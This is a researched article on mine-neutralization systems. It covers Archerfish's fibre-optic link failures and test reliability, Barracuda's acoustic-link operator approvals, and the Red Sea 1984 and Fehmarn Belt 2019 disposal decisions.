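Archerfish is an expendable neutralizer from the British company BAE Systems. The U.S. Navy launches it from the MH-60S helicopter, using a launcher built by the American company Raytheon. The Navy calls the launcher and vehicles together the Airborne Mine Neutralization System (AMNS), a name it also used for SeaFox on the MH-53E. *The Navy standard for airborne mine neutralization*, a page from Raytheon's parent company, RTX, lists Archerfish's weight as 15.5 kilograms, little more than a third of SeaFox's.

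The helicopter usually flies from a littoral combat ship, a small warship that can carry minehunting equipment. The Navy's older minehunters have wooden hulls and can work inside a minefield. The littoral combat ship has an aluminium hull and must stay outside, according to Military Times' *The US has counter-mine ships homeported in the Middle East* (2026), so it sends in the helicopter and uncrewed boats. The person who identifies the mine therefore sits at a console in the helicopter's cabin.

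### One engagement

The crew needs the mine's position from another sensor before it can use Archerfish. For mines near the surface, that sensor can be a laser detector that the same helicopter carries on a separate flight. For deeper mines it is usually sonar. Toombs's *Redefining the HSC Expeditionary Model* describes how Helicopter Sea Combat Squadron 21 did this in tests in 2022. The aircrew searched with the laser and the ship's crew searched with sonar, then the squadron re-equipped the helicopter and used AMNS against the contacts.

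At the contact, the crew lowers the launcher into the water. It holds up to four vehicles and releases them one at a time. According to the U.S. Navy's *AN/ASQ-235 Airborne Mine Neutralization System* (2025), the vehicle travels automatically to the edge of the search area while the launcher tracks its position by sound. The sensor operator then steers it manually to find the object, first with its sonar and then with its camera.

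BAE Systems' *Archerfish Mine Disposal System* (2025) describes a fast mode for transit and a hover mode for the last stage, when the operator can circle the object and view it from several angles. A single optical fibre, which unwinds from the rear of the vehicle, carries the images and the operator's commands. The Navy says the operator "performs positive mine identification via video before initiating warhead detonation". As with SeaFox, the operator also has to aim the shaped charge.

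Under this wording, the same person identifies the mine and fires. The Navy's description mentions nobody else in the decision, although the officer in charge of the clearance presumably decides beforehand which contacts the crew may attack. In a live-fire exercise off California in August 2022, that officer was ashore in San Diego, too far from the range for line-of-sight radio, so the squadron needed a satellite link throughout. Toombs does not mention whether the officer approved each shot. Doing so would have required the satellite link as well as the fibre.

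A SeaFox crew aboard a minehunter can compare the vehicle's pictures with the ship's sonar record. The helicopter crew apparently has no such record for comparison and relies on the position it was given, the launcher's tracking and what the vehicle detects.

BAE Systems, the manufacturer, says crews normally also destroy objects they have identified as harmless, to clear minelike contacts from the area. The Navy's description does not mention this practice. If American crews do the same, the operator's judgment often doesn't affect whether the object is destroyed. It still matters for the commander's understanding of the minefield, and when the object is near a pipeline or a wreck. Like SeaFox, Archerfish comes in a reusable inspection version.

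### When the fibre breaks

The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, assessed the system in 2014 after Navy trials flown from Virginia. According to *MH-60S*, in the office's annual report for that year, helicopter crews launched explosive and inert vehicles at dummy mines, some moored and some on the seabed. The crews met the Navy's requirement for successful neutralization only under limited conditions that DOT&E did not generally expect in combat. Most unsuccessful attack runs failed because the helicopter lost its fibre-optic link to the vehicle.

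The Navy blamed the seabed of sand and shells, presumably because the fibre dragged across the shells and snapped. DOT&E considered the root cause still unknown and noted that the Navy could expect to fight over similar seabeds, so the problem could recur in combat even if the Navy's explanation was correct. RTX advertises the link as "robust", but the problem occurred in trials that the crews flew only in weak currents.

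A break in the link cuts off both the video and the commands. If it happens during the approach, nobody has seen the object and the contact remains unidentified. If it happens a minute later, the operator may know that the object is a mine but be unable to order this vehicle to fire. In both cases the charge should stay unfired, since nothing in the published descriptions suggests that Archerfish can fire by itself.

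Because a person must approve the shot, a broken cable cannot lead to the destruction of the wrong object. That is the right outcome when nobody has identified the object. But the mine is still there, the crew has lost a vehicle, and the helicopter must stay longer or come back. The planned recognition software for Archerfish would not change this as long as a person has to approve the shot, because the approval must still reach the vehicle.

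The Navy's description of Archerfish does not specify whether a vehicle that loses its connection stops at once or hovers until its battery runs down, or whether its warhead disarms itself. The Navy describes the vehicle as negatively buoyant, meaning heavier than the water it displaces, so it must sink once its motors stop. If the warhead does not disarm itself, a live charge ends up on the seabed close to a suspected mine. The older AN/SLQ-48 floats to the surface if its cable breaks.

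The crew probably knows roughly where the vehicle went down, because the launcher tracks it by sound without needing the fibre. BAE Systems describes the warhead as an insensitive munition, designed to resist going off by accident from fire or shock. That makes the lost vehicle less dangerous to approach, but a diver would still have to treat it as live. The operator of the next Archerfish would also have to distinguish the lost vehicle from the target on the sonar display.

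### What 65 percent reliability means

DOT&E's *MH-60S* for fiscal 2016 reports that the neutralizer's reliability averaged 65 percent in testing, below the Navy's requirement of 85 percent. DOT&E defined reliability as the share of launched vehicles that work as designed, meaning they give the operator an opportunity to identify and neutralize a mine. The figure therefore covers only the steps before the operator's judgment, not how often operators identified objects correctly or how often the charge destroyed the mine. The chance of a successful attack was lower than 65 percent unless every opportunity ended in success.

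If each launch has a 65 percent chance of giving the operator an opportunity, a crew needs on average 1 ÷ 0.65, or about 1.5, launches per opportunity. The chance that two vehicles in a row fail to provide one is 0.35 × 0.35, or about 12 percent, so the chance of at least one opportunity in two launches is about 88 percent.

| | At the measured 65 percent | At the required 85 percent |
|---|---|---|
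| Average launches per opportunity | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Chance of at least one opportunity in two launches | 88 percent | 98 percent |
| Average opportunities from a full load of four | 2.6 | 3.4 |

A fully loaded helicopter would therefore probably deal with two or three contacts, whether or not they were mines, before it had to return for more vehicles.

The 88 percent figure holds only if the first vehicle's failure does not make the second's more likely. The test results make that doubtful. Reliability varied with the environment, and in the earlier trials the failure rate was highest for targets on the bottom. After trials in strong currents in 2013, a Navy test squadron concluded that the vehicle was ineffective in swift water. A second Archerfish sent over the same shells in the same current faces the conditions in which the first failed.

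Suppose, as an illustration, that the vehicle works 90 percent of the time in easy places and 40 percent of the time in difficult ones, and that half of all contacts lie in each. The average is still 65 percent, but the chance of at least one opportunity in two launches is now 99 percent in the easy places and 64 percent in the difficult ones, or 81.5 percent overall. An enemy who knew this would lay mines in the difficult places.

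In the 2015 trials, aircrews launched 107 inert vehicles against 66 targets, or 1.6 per target, according to DOT&E's *MH-60S* for fiscal 2015. This is close to the calculated 1.5, but the comparison is rough because the crews may have given up on some targets and attacked others more than once for the sake of the test. The trials also produced the highest reliability figure so far. DOT&E did not credit the vehicle with the improvement, because conditions had been favourable and the Navy had chosen not to attack most of the bottom targets.

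A commander in a real clearance could make the same choice. Where the link keeps breaking, it may be sensible to leave the bottom mines to divers, which would send people back into the minefield that the helicopter was meant to keep them out of.

### Limits on the operator's order

The helicopter crew also cannot attack mines moored close to the surface. The explosion would throw fragments and water up at the aircraft, so safety interlocks automatically block attacks above a set depth. DOT&E concluded that this ruled out attacking most of the mines in some likely scenarios, and that the Navy would have to call in a separate team of explosives specialists for them.

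A detonation requires the operator's approval, but the interlock can still prevent it. If a mine is above the limit, the operator cannot detonate the charge even after identifying the mine correctly. Few would object to an interlock that can only prevent an explosion, and this one protects the people in the helicopter. But a mission planner who assumes the operator can destroy every mine the sensors find will overestimate the system.

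In 2015 a crew's launch command also failed, and the inert vehicle stayed in the launcher. DOT&E noted that with live vehicles aboard, the crew would have had to jettison the whole launcher. That could have left up to four warheads on the seabed in an unplanned location.

The helicopter caused delays too. The ship in the 2015 trials spent 58 days under way. It was ready to use AMNS on 26 of them and the laser detector on 16. On the other 16, faults in the helicopter, the tow cable or the computers prevented the planned mine mission. DOT&E later calculated that the helicopter and its mine equipment had only an even chance of completing three AMNS flights of two and a half hours in one day without a failure. Each littoral combat ship has a single helicopter for this work, so a breakdown can leave the crew unable to inspect contacts it has found.

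### From 2016 to 2026

In June 2016 DOT&E warned Congress in a classified report that the MH-60S with AMNS would not be effective in combat. The Navy declared the system operational that November. In the memorandum announcing the decision, it acknowledged that it had not completed the operational testing that its requirements document made a condition for the declaration.

The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Acquisition of the Navy's Mine Countermeasures Mission Package* (2018) criticized this decision. The Navy's assistant secretary for acquisition disagreed, saying that the systems had met or exceeded their primary requirements in tests in 2015 and 2017 and that delay would hold up the replacement of old ships and helicopters. Navy officials added that the squadrons using the equipment had reported no problems. By then, though, the Navy had delivered only one AMNS unit to the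 fleet, so the lack of complaints offers little reassurance.

This dispute is partly about what counts as a fair test. A system can meet its requirements in calm water against moored targets and fail them over a shell-covered seabed in a current. The Inspector General accepted that AMNS had met its primary requirements in some environments. DOT&E also maintained that the Navy's 2015 results were wrong because the Navy had left out some test data. The public documents do not show who was right.

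The program office planned a version that would work at more depths and perhaps cope better with currents and rough seabeds. DOT&E reported in 2016 that the work was unfunded and that the Navy was looking to another vehicle, Barracuda, to make up for the shortcomings. The U.S. Navy's budget document *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2019) shows $3.3 million for AMNS development in 2018 and nothing from 2019 to 2024. Money for repairs or small changes could have come from elsewhere in the budget, but the Navy was evidently not planning a major redesign.

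Squadron 21 used the system a good deal in 2022. Toombs credits the aircrew and the ship's crew with detecting and neutralizing 46 training mines in tests of the littoral combat ship's equipment: 16 near the surface, 18 in mid-water and 12 on the bottom. The 16 near the surface are puzzling, since AMNS could not attack mines there in 2016. Either the Navy had changed the depth limit by 2022, or Toombs is counting some mines that the crews only detected. The 12 on the bottom are more interesting, because crews had avoided most such targets in 2015, but he does not report how many vehicles the crews used to neutralize them.

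In the August exercise, aircraft dropped live American mines off San Clemente Island, underwater vehicles found them, and the squadron identified and attacked them with explosive Archerfish. Ross (2022), in *MCM Live Fire Exercise*, photographed the helicopter there on 26 August. The exercise was more realistic than trials against inert shapes, and Toombs calls it a key source of data, but he does not say how many links broke. At a multinational exercise in Southern California the month before, the squadron had found that it lacked people to analyse sonar data and keep track of contacts. The operator's camera is of little use if the list of contacts is wrong. Another unit had lent the squadron a few mine specialists.

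The Navy counted its operational testing of the ship's mine equipment as complete in August 2022, according to Navy Times' *US Navy declares its mine countermeasures suite ready for operations* (2023). But DOT&E's *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)* for fiscal 2023 lists the testing as incomplete, because the Navy had not supplied the necessary data on AMNS and the laser detector. DOT&E thought AMNS unlikely to be reliable enough, but the latest data it had were limited and dated from 2016. The 65 percent average therefore describes the system of roughly a decade ago. The Navy may have since improved the vehicle or the way crews handle the fibre, but there is no later public figure to show it.

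In *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)* for fiscal 2024, DOT&E asked the Navy to fund and schedule a proper test in 2025, but the Navy did not hold one. According to DOT&E's *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)* for fiscal 2025, the Navy had handed over some data from use in the fleet, but too little for a judgment, and the program office did not intend to carry out the missing evaluation. DOT&E therefore asked the Navy instead to either update its test plan or put in writing that it was giving up testing. The Secretary of the Navy had already certified the new ships in June 2025 as a replacement for the old minehunters and the MH-53E helicopters in the Middle East.

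Retired officers who spoke to Military Times in March 2026 disagreed about the new equipment as a whole. Captain Anthony Cowden doubted that it could match the old minehunters and worried that it was unproven in combat. Captain Mike Sparks, who had commanded a minehunter in the Gulf, was sceptical at first but now expected it to succeed, partly because people had doubted his own ship too. Neither said he had seen how often the fibre breaks.

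The Navy is still buying the vehicle, and in June 2025 it placed a $10.5 million order with BAE Systems for explosive Archerfish and kits of fibre-optic spools, according to Army Recognition's *US Navy Upgrades Mine Warfare Capabilities With New Archerfish Neutralizer Contract* (2025). Their operators will still need an unbroken cable to see the mine and to fire.

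## Barracuda, the operator's decision without a fibre-optic cable

Raytheon is developing Barracuda for the U.S. Navy as an expendable neutralizer that needs no fibre-optic cable. Most failed attack runs in the Archerfish trials came from a lost fibre-optic link, which cannot happen to Barracuda. But its signals have to travel through the water as sound, which carries too little data for live video. Barracuda therefore has to find the object and stay with it unaided, and a person judges the object from the data it sends. According to Raytheon, an operator far from the target makes "the final decision for neutralization".

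The vehicle weighs 26 pounds (about 12 kilograms) and comes in a tube the size of a sonobuoy's. A sonobuoy is a listening device that aircraft drop into the sea to detect submarines. Naval Sea Systems Command set the size in a notice to industry, *The Barracuda Mine Neutralizer Sources Sought/Request for Information* (2017), so that other ships or aircraft with a suitable launcher might eventually use the vehicle. It may now be longer than a sonobuoy. Military Aerospace's *Raytheon to build unmanned underwater vehicle (UUV) with explosive warhead* (2023) gives a length of about three feet, like a sonobuoy, but the magazine Seapower reported 48 inches in January 2024. The Navy also changed the wording in its slides from a sonobuoy "form factor" in 2019 to a sonobuoy "diameter form factor" in 2020.

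Barracuda's first task is to attack mines near the surface, which Archerfish cannot do because the blast would endanger the helicopter above. Barracuda launches from an uncrewed boat. Raytheon says the vehicle can also deal with mines in mid-water and on the seabed, but HigherGov's *Surface & Shallow Water Mine Countermeasures*, a commercial summary of the Navy's budget documents, lists those capabilities as possible later additions.

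### From the boat to the mine

An uncrewed boat first tows a sonar, the AN/AQS-20C, to locate contacts. A boat of the same type then carries Barracuda to a contact. The U.S. Navy's *Mine Countermeasures Unmanned Surface Vehicle (MCM USV)* (2025) describes separate equipment sets for hunting and neutralizing, so the crew would have to use a second boat or refit the first. Defense Media Network's *Raytheon Barracuda Concept Rapidly Identifies and Neutralizes Mines at Sea* describes Raytheon's earlier idea of one craft that would detect and destroy mines in a single outing. A company executive expected this to cut weeks or months of work to days or hours.

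The launcher releases the vehicle and a communications buoy, which floats on the surface and links sound in the water to radio in the air. The buoy sends navigation data to the vehicle and status reports to the host platform. Four small water jets drive Barracuda to the reported position, where it searches for the object with its sonar. When it is close enough, its camera takes pictures for the operator. Andy Wilde, a Raytheon director, said that the vehicle stops and hovers two to three feet from the mine, according to Kris Osborn of the website Warrior Maven. If the operator approves, the vehicle fires a shaped charge.

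A SeaFox pilot normally brings the vehicle into firing position, but with Barracuda, software presumably does that. Seapower describes the vehicle being steered to the mine after the operator has confirmed it, but steering by hand would be difficult over a slow acoustic link. If the vehicle is a kilometre from the buoy, sound takes about two-thirds of a second each way, so the pilot would see the effect of a correction more than a second late. The operator still identifies the mine and decides whether to destroy it, but probably does not aim the charge.

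### Is there a cable or not?

Raytheon calls Barracuda untethered, and in 2017 the Navy specified wireless communications and "tetherless operation" from the boat. But according to a January 2024 Seapower article, a tether connects the vehicle to its buoy. If that tether contains a fibre, it could carry live video, which the buoy might then relay by radio.

Raytheon is probably right. The company describes the link between buoy and vehicle as acoustic, and Seapower itself calls the buoy an acoustic data link, which would have little purpose if a cable did the same job. Wilde described an acoustic modem, a device that sends data as sound. Seapower's "tethered" may be a loose word for this connection. The Navy's wording concerns the boat, so it does not strictly rule out a light cable between vehicle and buoy, but none of the descriptions mentions a function for one.

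In the tests of early 2025, Barracuda still ran on a tether to its controlling craft, according to Seapower's *Sea-Air-Space*. Bill Guarini, a Raytheon director, said that the tether only collected data and carried no commands (Fabey 2025, *Navy League 2025*). Such a tether does not make the vehicle remotely controlled, though it may have given the engineers a much better view of what the vehicle was doing than a crew would have in service.

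### Eighty seconds for one picture

Neither the Navy nor Raytheon has published the speed of Barracuda's acoustic link. *NemeSys* (Abdullah, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), a paper on an experimental underwater robot, puts the usual capacity of such links below 10 kilobits a second. At an illustrative 5 kilobits a second, a 50-kilobyte still picture (400 kilobits) would take 80 seconds to send. Compressed live video at a modest 1.5 megabits a second would need 300 times that capacity.

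| What the link carries | Size | Time at 5 kilobits a second |
|---|---|---|
| A command | 100 bits | 0.02 seconds |
| One small picture | 10 kilobytes | 16 seconds |
| One picture | 50 kilobytes | 80 seconds |
| Five pictures | 250 kilobytes | 6 minutes 40 seconds |
| One minute of video | 11.25 megabytes | 5 hours |

Abdullah and colleagues used a 100-bit command, including extra bits for correcting errors, to give their robot a new task. An approval to fire could be equally short, so it would take almost no time to send, while the evidence the operator needs to make the decision may take more than a minute.

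These times assume that every part of the picture arrives intact. Sound also reaches the receiver after reflecting off the surface and the seabed, so the signal overlaps with its own echoes, and the vehicle may have to send parts of the picture again. Shallow water and waves make this worse, and Barracuda's first targets are mines near the surface. But the buoy may float quite close to the vehicle, and acoustic links generally carry data faster over short distances.

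The vehicle has to stay beside the object while the picture is transmitted and the operator decides. The picture is already more than a minute old when the operator sees it. In a one-knot current, a vehicle that stopped correcting its position would drift about 40 metres in 80 seconds. The delay hardly affects the identification, because the object does not change, but the approval is sound only if the vehicle is still beside the object in the picture.

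Wilde spoke of sending a "video image" to the operator. If the link is acoustic, he probably meant a still from the camera.

### Approving what the software selected

Captain Danielle George, then the Navy's mine warfare program manager, told Osborn and others about a demonstration in the summer of 2019 in which the team towed a sonar behind a substitute for the uncrewed boat. Software recognized a target and sent the operator a snapshot with, in her words, the question "do you want me to blow this up?"

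Barracuda's operator sees only what the software selects, whereas an Archerfish operator can circle an object and inspect any side that looks doubtful. If Barracuda's software sends the picture that best matches a mine, the operator may receive a convincing view of an oil drum and never see the angle that would show it is not a mine. A high confidence score adds little independent evidence, since the same software chose the picture and calculated the score. The software also proposes an answer, and an operator who has approved twenty correct proposals may look less carefully at the next.

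The Navy could reduce this problem by requiring views from fixed angles, regardless of how well they match, and by letting the operator ask for more. Five pictures would take less than seven minutes at the illustrative rate. A SeaFox crew needs longer than that to identify a contact, so sending several pictures seems feasible if the battery lasts and the vehicle can hold its position.

A still picture also gives a Barracuda operator time to study it, measure the object and ask a colleague, whereas the operator of a cabled vehicle has to steer, look and judge at once, perhaps in a strong current. Whether navies would use the time this way is less certain, because Raytheon also advertises that the vehicle increases "operator bandwidth", which presumably means that one person can handle more mines.

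The operator may already have a picture of a mine on the seabed, because the towed sonar carries an optical sensor that produces images of bottom mines, with enough range data to build a three-dimensional view. Barracuda's picture would then mainly confirm that the vehicle had found the same object. The Navy describes this sensor only for bottom mines, so the vehicle's own pictures may be the only ones of the near-surface mines that Barracuda is to attack first. *U.S. Navy Mine Warfare Programs* (George, 2019) is consistent with this, listing identification among the vehicle's tasks.

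If the software cannot find a contact again or rejects it as harmless, the operator is never asked about it. The vehicle would have to report such cases, and someone would have to keep the contact on the list.

### When no answer comes

The operator sits aboard a littoral combat ship or ashore. If the messages go through the uncrewed boat, an approval travels by radio to the boat, by radio to the buoy and by sound to the vehicle. If, for example, each link worked 95 percent of the time and failures were independent, the whole chain would work about 86 percent of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95).

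The published descriptions do not cover what Barracuda does if the operator's answer never arrives. Because a human must authorize the shot, the vehicle cannot treat a missing answer as approval and must not fire. It could wait and send the picture again. If the ship sent a short receipt for each picture, the software could distinguish a lost picture from an operator who is still deciding.

The operator's approval can also arrive too late, after a wave has pushed the vehicle away and it has locked onto something else nearby. Approval should lapse whenever the vehicle loses track of the object, and the operator should then get a new picture. Software can enforce this rule only if it detects the loss, which would be difficult with two similar objects close together.

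A picture of the mine also does not show whether this is a good moment to destroy it. A fishing boat may have come near, for example. The uncrewed boat carries radar and cameras that could show this if it is close enough and its radio link is working. If the operator changes his mind after approving, the order to stop has to reach the vehicle before it fires.

Eventually the battery runs low. If the vehicle then sinks, it leaves a live charge close to a suspected mine, as a lost Archerfish may. If it surfaces, it becomes a floating explosive, and the uncrewed boat has nobody aboard to pick it up. It could instead move away and blow itself up, but that would also be a detonation without a fresh order, so someone would have to approve the procedure and a safe area before launch.

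The Navy asked for a low-cost vehicle, and a low price would make it easier for an operator to refuse to authorize detonation when the image is doubtful. Raytheon received a $25.5 million order in June 2023, at about the time it began building 128 vehicles for development. If the order covered all of them, each cost about $199,000, roughly twice the price of a SeaFox combat round in 2012. Production vehicles should cost less, but the Navy has published no price for them.

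### Narragansett Bay, 2025

Raytheon tested an engineering model of Barracuda in Narragansett Bay, Rhode Island, for about two months in early 2025. In earlier tests in simulated ocean conditions, the vehicle detected and tracked a target and held its position on its own, according to Defense and Munitions.

In July the company announced the first untethered, semi-autonomous run in open water. ASDNews' *Raytheon Demos Autonomous Capabilities of its Barracuda Mine Neutralizer* (2025) reprints the announcement, in which the company credits the vehicle with navigating, communicating, and detecting and identifying targets by itself. Shephard's *Raytheon’s Barracuda completes anti-mine tests as company looks to expand role* (2025) had already reported untethered tests in April, the same week that Fabey and Seapower described a tether. Either the run took place around then and Raytheon announced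 it three months later, or Shephard misunderstood the company.

The test is reasonable evidence that the vehicle can operate without a cable. The announcement does not give the number of runs or failures, the strength of the current, or the distance over which the vehicle communicated. It does not mention a live charge, or an operator receiving a picture and sending back approval. The meaning of "identify" is also unclear. It could mean only that software matched an object to a stored shape, which is less than a person does in recognizing a mine and its type. The targets may have been few and familiar. Guarini told Fabey that the company was using these tests to record different mine shapes, so the recognition software was probably still at an early stage.

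The Navy planned to hold its own trials later. At an exercise in May 2025, its engineers gave sailors a hands-on display of Barracuda and asked for their comments (Roman, 2025, *Navy lab's mine warfare technologies put to the test at IBP 25.5*).

### A schedule that keeps moving

In January 2019 the Navy planned to decide on production in spring 2023 and have Barracuda ready for first use by September 2024. But Raytheon did not finish the critical design review, the check that comes before building test vehicles, until July 2023. In April 2025 Guarini expected operational testing and first use in 2027. That July, Raytheon gave the date as "by 2030", which could still mean 2027 but allows for three more years of delay.

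The Navy's latest forecast makes 2027 look unlikely. HigherGov's *Barracuda Mine Neutralization* (2025), published in December, lists a production contract worth $100 million to $250 million, which the Navy intends to award to Raytheon without competition around the first quarter of 2028. The DOT&E report of March 2026 still describes Barracuda as in development for future integration with the uncrewed boat, and Raytheon's product page places it in formal contractor testing, the stage before the Navy's developmental tests. The littoral combat ships that replaced the old minehunters in the Middle East therefore have to operate without it for now.

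The operator's role could change before then. George told Osborn that Barracuda could work autonomously but that the Navy did not plan to use it that way. Seapower added the words "for now" when describing the operator's role.

### A larger vehicle for the seabed

Raytheon is also investing in a larger vehicle based on Barracuda that is meant to dive deeper, travel faster and farther, and carry more. The company intends it for "subsea and seabed warfare", a term that usually covers attacking or protecting things such as cables, pipelines and underwater sensors. Raytheon would not give Shephard any design details, so it is unclear whether the vehicle will carry explosives.

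A few pictures sent over an acoustic link would be a weaker basis for approving an attack on a seabed cable than on a mine. An operator who mistakes a drum for a mine usually only wastes a vehicle. Before approving an attack on a cable, the operator would have to know who owned it and what its loss would do, which no picture shows.

Raytheon has since demonstrated another large underwater vehicle, the 34-foot Hadalus, built with Composite Energy Technologies. RTX (2026) announced it in August without mentioning Barracuda, so Hadalus is probably a separate project.

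## The Red Sea in 1984 and the Fehmarn Belt in 2019, choosing what to do with an identified mine

Two of the four decisions in mine disposal are whether an object is a mine and whether to destroy it now. Crews often treat the second as following from the first, but two clearances show why it may not. In 1984 a British team found a modern mine in the Gulf of Suez and dismantled it instead of blowing it up. In 2019 a NATO unit blew up 42 old British mines in a protected part of the Baltic, and in the following months people found dead porpoises with blast injuries along the German coast.

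### A clean cylinder in the Gulf of Suez

Between 9 July and 15 August 1984, explosions damaged 17 merchant ships in the Gulf of Suez and near Bab al-Mandeb, the strait at the southern end of the Red Sea, according to O'Flaherty's *The Red Sea 1984*. Egypt and Saudi Arabia asked for help. Britain, France, Italy and the Netherlands sent minehunters, and the United States sent helicopters. Each navy searched its own area under its own command.

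Most of them found nothing recent. The Italians thoroughly investigated 236 of their 483 contacts and judged all of them harmless. The French found ten influence mines on the seabed, so overgrown that they had to be left over from earlier wars. The French detonated them, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1984).

The British minehunter HMS Gavinton found and destroyed a German GC bottom mine from the Second World War. Then, on 12 September, it found another object at a depth of 42 metres, on the edge of the lane for ships leaving the Suez Canal. The object was clean and half buried in mud. The crew sent down a remotely operated vehicle, but its pictures were inconclusive. In *Writing U.S. Naval Operational History 1980–2010*, Truver takes the lack of sea growth as a sign that the object had not been there long, and writes that nobody in the West had seen the design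 before.

British spokesmen went on calling it "a minelike object" until 23 September, though the navy was already moving it by then. A Washington Post headline of 18 September, listed in a Naval History and Heritage Command bibliography, reads "British Moving Possible Mine from Red Sea". The crew was probably surer than the spokesmen that it was a mine, but the British had evidently decided to keep it intact before they were ready to call it one in public. They could not establish its type without recovering it.

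A Royal Navy clearance diver made the mine safe on the seabed. The team then lifted it and towed it ashore, where bomb disposal experts dismantled it. *Revisiting the 1984 Naval Mining of the Red Sea* (Mobley, 2022) reports that they cut it in two, sent the electronics to Britain and removed the explosive with steam.

Neither O'Flaherty nor Mobley names the person who chose to recover the mine. Gavinton's commanding officer, Lieutenant Commander Nigel Bruen, was a clearance diving specialist. MCDOA, an association of Royal Navy minewarfare and clearance diving officers, records that he was honoured for the recovery. He presumably had a large part in the decision, but bringing a live mine ashore in Egypt must also have involved his superiors and the Egyptian authorities.

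Recovery also put a diver beside the mine, a danger the vehicle was meant to avoid. The London Gazette's *Honours and Awards* (1985) announced the Queen's Gallantry Medal for one diver, Terence Settle, and a commendation for another, Raymond Rowlands. Whoever chose recovery had to weigh what the navy might learn from the mine against the risk to the divers' lives.

### What the British learned

British and American analysts had expected a small modern mine with about 100 kilograms of explosive, because most of the ships had suffered fairly light damage. The CIA's leading candidate was the Italian Manta. The recovered mine was Soviet-made and held more than 700 kilograms of explosive, which the CIA said was enough to damage a supertanker beyond repair. The British clearance commander later suggested that the mines' sensors were so sensitive that they exploded while ships were still too far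 away to be sunk.

Whoever laid the mine had set its clock to arm it after 8 days and 19 hours. An electrical fault, probably a manufacturing defect, had kept the clock from starting, so the mine presumably never armed itself. That would explain how it survived beside a busy shipping lane, but the diver who approached it could not have known about the fault.

The clock setting also supported the case against the Ghat, a Libyan ferry that passed south through the canal on 6 July and north again on 22 July. In Mobley's reconstruction, the ferry mined the northern Red Sea on 19 July, on its way back. A mine laid then would have armed around 27 July, the day a cluster of explosions began in the Gulf of Suez. A mine laid on the way south, around 7 July, would have armed by about 16 July, some eleven days before those explosions began.

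This fits well but is still circumstantial. The recovery gave solid evidence about the weapon and much weaker evidence about who had used it. In November a defence minister told Parliament that the government did not know who had laid the mine and so could not protest to anyone, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 15 November 1984 vol 67 c343W* (1984).

If Gavinton had detonated the object, the size of the explosion would have shown that the charge was large, but the blast would have destroyed the clock, the sensors and the ship counter, which determines how many ships a mine lets pass before it explodes. Knowledge of the mine also remained useful, because Libya later supplied Iran with mines of the same type, according to CIA reporting cited by Mobley.

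A British briefing after the operation described a "considerable delay" before the other nations hunting for the same mines heard about the find. If one of their crews had come across a second mine in the meantime, it might have sent a diver to recover a type the British already had, or approached the mine without knowing how it worked.

### The same type of mine, two decisions

Cisatlantic's *Part Of The Team*, an account of clearance divers' work, describes detonating a mine where it lies as the preferred method, unless it is the first find of its type. But a mine often lies close to something sensitive, and then divers have to make the mine safe before bringing it up for disposal.

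The Royal Navy dealt with German GC mines in two ways. Gavinton's crew destroyed theirs in the Gulf of Suez. In February 1970, a clearance team under Lieutenant Colin Churcher made one safe in a reservoir in Walthamstow, London. It held 1,500 pounds (about 680 kilograms) of explosive and lay near factories and houses, and according to MCDOA, exploding it there was "out of the question". Churcher removed the detonator plates and cut the leads, and the team steamed out the explosive and burned it the next morning. A perfect photograph would have identified either mine as a GC, but it would not have helped anyone choose between the two methods.

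Disposal teams sometimes move a mine before detonating it. In December 2020 fishermen in the Firth of Clyde, in Scotland, trawled up a German mine that still contained around 350 kilograms of explosive. Lifeboat and coastguard crews evacuated the seven fishermen, and the trawler sailed to a bay on the Isle of Bute to meet navy divers. The divers judged the mine to be in pristine condition, lowered it to the seabed off the beach and blew it up, according to the Royal Navy's *Navy divers end threat posed by wartime mine with huge bang* (2020).

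SeaFox, Archerfish and Barracuda cannot recover a mine. Their operators can destroy it in place or leave it alone, and anything else requires divers or different equipment. If only expendable neutralizers are aboard, the choice of equipment has already ruled out recovery.

### Forty-two mines in the Fehmarn Belt

From 28 to 31 August 2019, a NATO unit detonated 42 British ground mines (also called bottom mines) from the Second World War in the Fehmarn Belt, a strait between the German island of Fehmarn and the Danish island of Lolland. The detonations took place inside a German marine protected area. Harbour porpoises, small whales that navigate and find food by sound, live in these waters, and their calves still depend on their mothers in late August.

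In *Blast injury on harbour porpoises (Phocoena phocoena) from the Baltic Sea*, published in 2022, Siebert and colleagues examined 24 porpoises found dead along the coast of Schleswig-Holstein between September and November. Eight had injuries that suggested a blast, including tiny fractures and dislocations of the middle ear bones and bleeding in the fatty tissue that conducts sound. Two more had signs of blast injury, but one had also been caught in fishing gear and the other had also suffered blunt trauma. The remaining 14 had died of various causes, two of them unclear.

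The link to the August detonations is plausible but unproven. Ear injuries can show that an animal was near an explosion, but not which one. Some of the porpoises turned up weeks or months later, and a carcass can drift a long way. Finding eight injured porpoises out of 24 also doesn't mean that the blasts injured a third of the local population, because the sample contains only dead animals found on shore. It could also miss many deaths, since it excludes animals that sank or drifted to Denmark.

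A different disposal vehicle would not have helped the porpoises much, because the noise comes mainly from the mine's own explosive. As a rule of thumb, the distance at which a blast produces a given peak pressure grows with the cube root of the charge. A bottom mine with 700 kilograms of explosive has 500 times the charge of a SeaFox, so it produces the same peak pressure about eight times as far away. Breaking the mine open without detonating it would be much quieter but would leave explosive on the seabed. A curtain of air bubbles around the mine can weaken the shock, but it takes time and equipment to set up.

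Siebert and colleagues' summary describes the method only as blasting by a NATO unit. It does not specify whether divers or vehicles laid the charges, or which authority approved the detonations. If divers laid them, this was not a case of remote disposal, though the question of whether to detonate would have been the same. Conservation groups complained that Germany's Federal Agency for Nature Conservation, which manages protected areas in these waters, had been left out of the decision.

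The mines had been there for more than 70 years. They may have been a real danger to ships or fishing gear, but their destruction could very likely have been delayed for a consultation or for bubble curtains.

Siebert and colleagues called for better protection against underwater noise. The German government later set aside 100 million euros to recover old munitions from the North Sea and the Baltic, and trial clearance began in the Bay of Lübeck in 2024. The government started that programme mostly because dumped munitions leak toxic substances, so the porpoises were at most one reason for it.

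### Whose waters

The International Court of Justice considered mine clearance in another state's waters in its 1949 Corfu Channel judgment. On 22 October 1946 two British destroyers had struck mines off the Albanian coast, and more than 40 men died. Three weeks later the Royal Navy swept the channel without Albania's consent. It cut loose 22 moored mines and took two to Malta for examination.

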